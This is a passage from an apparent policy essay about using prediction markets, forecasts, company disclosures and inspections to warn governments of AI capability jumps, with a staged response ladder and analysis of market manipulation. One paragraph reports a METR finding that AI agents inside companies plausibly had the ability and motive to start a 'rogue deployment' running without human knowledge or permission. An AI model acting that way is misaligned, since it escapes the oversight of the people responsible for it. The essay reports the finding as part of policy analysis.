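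Ukraine seems to use forecasts more directly. According to a person Ingber interviewed, Ukrainian officials write questions for Glimt, a Swedish site where members of the public make forecasts, and some of the results go into Ukrainian intelligence analysis. The same person said that Russia was trying to distort the forecasts.

### What disaster aid does differently

Humanitarian organizations use *forecast-based financing* to make sure that somebody acts on an uncertain forecast. They agree beforehand which forecast will trigger aid, what the aid will be and who will pay for it. When the forecast reaches the trigger, the money goes out without another debate.

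The United Nations used this method in Bangladesh in July 2020, with $5.2 million from its emergency fund. The plan had two triggers. The first, a forecast of more than a 50% chance of a one-in-five-year flood on the Jamuna river, came on 4 July, and the agencies began preparing. The second came on 11 July, when a shorter-range forecast by Bangladesh's flood centre reached the agreed river level. Tens of thousands of families then got help before the worst of the flood, including cash payments of about $53 per household.

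A 50% trigger also means accepting false alarms, which could be up to half of the first-stage alarms if the forecasts are well calibrated. That is acceptable when preparation costs little, and cash still helps a poor family if the river doesn't flood. Because everyone has accepted the false alarms beforehand, one July without a flood is no reason to blame the person who released the money or to abandon the plan.

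The method is harder to apply to AI than to floods because capability jumps have no record comparable to the decades of river data on which flood forecasters can test a trigger. Traders and AI companies also react to forecasts, unlike rivers. A government could still copy the method's main features by fixing the triggers and the budget in advance, starting with cheap steps, and writing down how many false alarms it will tolerate.

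### From alarm to action

For AI, a government could use four stages, each with a time limit. The times below are illustrative and would have to be shorter for a release expected within days.

| Stage | What starts it | Who acts | Time limit | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | An abnormal shift in one series | Analyst on duty at the government's AI institute | Same day | Look for news, a single large trader or a technical cause, and compare related contracts |
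| Inquiry | The check finds no harmless explanation | The institute and a named contact at each company | Two working days | Ask about unreleased models and convene specialists |
| Tests | A company confirms an advance or can't rule one out | The institute's testers and the company | Two weeks | Test the newest internal model for the capability in question |
| Protection | The tests confirm a jump | Ministers and company leaders | Agreed in advance | Warn software makers, restrict access or delay the release |

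The confirmation must come from a different kind of source, such as a test result, a company's written answer or something an inspector has seen. A second market or an article quoting the first market's odds does not count, because neither is independent. If a company refuses to answer, the institute should go ahead with the tests, because otherwise companies could easily stop an inquiry by not responding.

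Existing rules contain parts of this ladder. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* asks companies to run light, often automated tests at chosen trigger points, such as a date, a stage of development or an amount of computing power. Poor results lead to deeper tests or a full risk assessment. These triggers are only examples, so a company could add an abnormal shift in a forecast. The Joint Research Centre, the EU's scientific service, recommends a similar approach in which only some models undergo the most rigorous and expensive safety tests. Anthropic notes that it may be sensible to add thresholds with less demanding measures ahead of its threshold for automated research.

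To learn whether the alarms work, the analyst has to record each one before knowing how it turns out. The record should contain the time, the series, the size of the shift, the probability the analyst gives to a jump, and every step taken with its cost. After a fixed period, say 60 days, someone else checks whether a jump became public and when the first report appeared. The definition of a jump has to be set beforehand, for example as a score above the range that should contain 90% of record-setting models. The institute also needs a list of all jumps that came without an alarm, because it can't calculate recall, the share of jumps that an alarm preceded, from the alarm records alone.

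Judging the system will take years. If five of the first 20 alarms are right, the measured precision is 25%, but the true value could plausibly be between 9% and 49%. At 9%, and with the invented costs in the table, questioning companies would be the only response still worthwhile. Officials should therefore be slow to tie expensive responses to a new forecast series, even after a good first year.

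### When people know that a price triggers policy

If a signal triggers action by governments or companies, people have a reason to manipulate it. About $8,100 of one-sided trading typically accompanies a five-point move in Polymarket's technology contracts. A competitor might be willing to spend a hundred times that if the price alone could halt a rival's product for a month. A company that wanted to avoid an inspection could instead sell contracts to keep the price low.

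The graded response removes most of the reward for faking an alarm. A false alarm by itself leads only to a few questions, and the expensive steps depend on tests that a trader can't influence. The institute can also keep its exact thresholds secret and use average prices over several hours. But with secret thresholds, the public could not check whether officials had followed the agreed trigger, and that check is part of what makes disaster aid work. An auditor with access to the thresholds could do it instead. Someone who holds a price down is harder to catch, so a quiet market should never be a reason to cancel a routine inspection.

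Even honest traders can make a price useless if they know how officials will respond to it. Suppose a company has an 80% chance of releasing a powerful model in June, and a regulator will block the release whenever the market puts the chance above 50%. No price can be accurate, because the price affects whether the release happens. Any price above 50% would be too high, since the regulator would block the release. Any price of 50% or less would be too low, since the regulator would do nothing and the release would still be 80% likely.

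The problem largely disappears if the contract depends on something the response won't change. Blocking a release doesn't alter how well an existing model does on an official test, so a contract on that score would mean the same thing whether or not the regulator acts, as long as the test still takes place.

### When a warning is also a leak

A public price that reveals a secret to officials reveals it to everyone else at the same time. The Wall Street Journal's *Gambling Is an Intelligence Asset* (2026) makes this argument about military secrets. That February, Israeli authorities had indicted a reservist and a civilian over Polymarket bets that allegedly drew on classified intelligence.

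Traders who copy suspected insiders spread such leaks further by making the original bets more visible. According to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, the suspected insiders earned an average return of 132%, while large traders lost 2% and automated accounts lost 1%, so copying did not make those two groups profitable overall.

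Officials can't count on the platforms to stop such trades. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Ultimate Price of Prediction Markets* argues that they are the markets "working as designed", and Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has publicly called the gathering of closely held information a good thing. Keeping inside information out of a market would reduce leaks but also give officials less warning.

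A market price can reveal that a company probably has a much stronger model, but not how the company built it. This leak would help a rival less than a stolen file, but it may still be enough to make the rival hurry. Some companies' safety policies include clauses that let them consider going ahead with a more capable model because competitors are deploying potentially unsafe ones. EU officials told companies in July 2026 to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. A false alarm about one company's progress could give another an excuse to use its clause.

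### Asking the companies directly

Governments could require AI companies to disclose information that officials would otherwise have to infer from prices. In the first half of 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information such as how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. Officials could not have learned this from any existing contract or leaderboard.

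| Source | Earliest useful moment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public prices and forecasts | When someone with knowledge trades or forecasts | Many false alarms, and often no suitable question |
| Companies' own timeline estimates | Before the model exists | Companies may update them slowly or shade them |
| Mandatory reports | At the deadline set by law | Late if the deadline depends on the release |
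| Inspection of internal models | During training or internal tests | Needs access, skilled staff and the right to share results |

Reporting deadlines matter as much as the duty to report. Under the EU Code, a company must confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before releasing a model, then send it to the AI Office within five business days, so the office could receive it as late as about a week before release. For Claude Mythos Preview, a duty to report unusual results within days of the first internal test would have given a government over a month more notice.

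Inspection also has gaps. A company can only report what it has noticed, and Anthropic admits it was late to recognize an acceleration. A company may also misread its data, so outside reviewers need access to the evidence as well as the summary. METR had that access but could not publish much of what it found most informative. A government cannot inspect a laboratory in a country that refuses, although anyone can still bet on what that laboratory will do.

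Public signals are most useful as tip-offs. If the price of a prediction-market contract on a company's next model jumps and the company has reported nothing unusual, an inspector has a specific reason to ask why. The price adds no new information if the company reported a capability jump weeks ago. A government that can't afford both inspectors and market monitoring should pay for inspectors, and watch prices mainly for developers that its inspectors can't reach.

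### Paying for better markets

Most existing contracts are about which company will lead a ranking or when a product will come out. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* proposes that AI companies, other large technology firms and charitable donors pay for better ones, including contracts on benchmark scores and on employment in particular occupations. Without a subsidy, traders stay away from such markets because there is nobody to trade with, so prices stay uninformative.

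A sponsor can provide money for both sides of a contract, or reward traders who place offers close to the current price. The economist Robin Hanson's *logarithmic market scoring rule* offers a way to do the former with a fixed maximum loss. A computer program always stands ready to trade, and sets the price of a "Yes" contract at

p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Here *y* and *n* are the numbers of Yes and No contracts outstanding, and *b* determines how many contracts it takes to move the price. If the market opens at a low price p₀, the most the sponsor can lose is *b* × ln(1/p₀).

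Suppose a sponsor risks $100,000 on a contract that opens at 20%, which makes *b* about 62,000. A trader would then need about $8,300 to push the price to 30%, and would lose only about $1,600 of it on average if 20% was the right probability. But an employee who knows that the answer is Yes can make almost the whole $100,000 by buying until the price is near 100%. If the sponsor risks $10 million instead, the cost of distorting the price and the reward for leaking are both a hundred times larger. The sponsor can't increase one without the other unless it excludes insiders, who often know the most.

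*How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* accepts some leaking in exchange for showing the public what happens inside AI companies. It lists several difficulties, including that staff could use their knowledge and their companies' AI systems to become even richer. Markets may also fail on the most extreme outcomes, since a contract that pays out after a catastrophe is worth little to someone who doesn't expect to survive it or to keep their money.

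Forgone interest also lowers the prices of long contracts. If safe investments earn 4% a year and the platform pays nothing on money tied up in a contract, even someone certain that an event will happen in five years should pay no more than about $0.82 for a contract that will pay $1. An official who read that price as a probability would infer 82% instead of 100%.

Funding also can't make up for a badly chosen question. According to *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, a good contract has an outcome that anyone can check, relies on data that will keep appearing in the same form, is hard for a trader to influence, and interests enough people. Official employment figures for large occupations do well on the first three points, but they come out once a year and change long after the technology does. Benchmark scores change much sooner, but a developer can influence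 its own score and choose when to publish it. A test that an independent body runs on a fixed schedule would be a reasonable compromise.

Even then, someone has to announce the result, and large bets put pressure on that person. Goodell Ugalde's *How Markets Price Reality* describes how the Israeli journalist Emanuel Fabian published a minor update about a missile strike near Jerusalem, then learned that more than $23 million in Polymarket bets depended on it. An evaluator whose test settled a heavily subsidized AI contract would be in the same position. Goodell Ugalde would rather have governments invest in public forecasting without betting.

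The proposal's supporters acknowledge that nobody knows how large a subsidy would have to be. One commenter warned that a few big sponsors with similar views could produce a busy market and a price that implies confidence without adding information. A sensible trial would therefore be small, use independently run tests, and compare the market's forecasts with those of a contest on the same questions. Metaculus already runs such a contest on AI and jobs, with $35,000 in prizes. Participants can't win more by staking more, so an insider has much less to gain from a secret. The contest also has a team of paid forecasters who publish their reasoning, so officials can read why a forecast moved.
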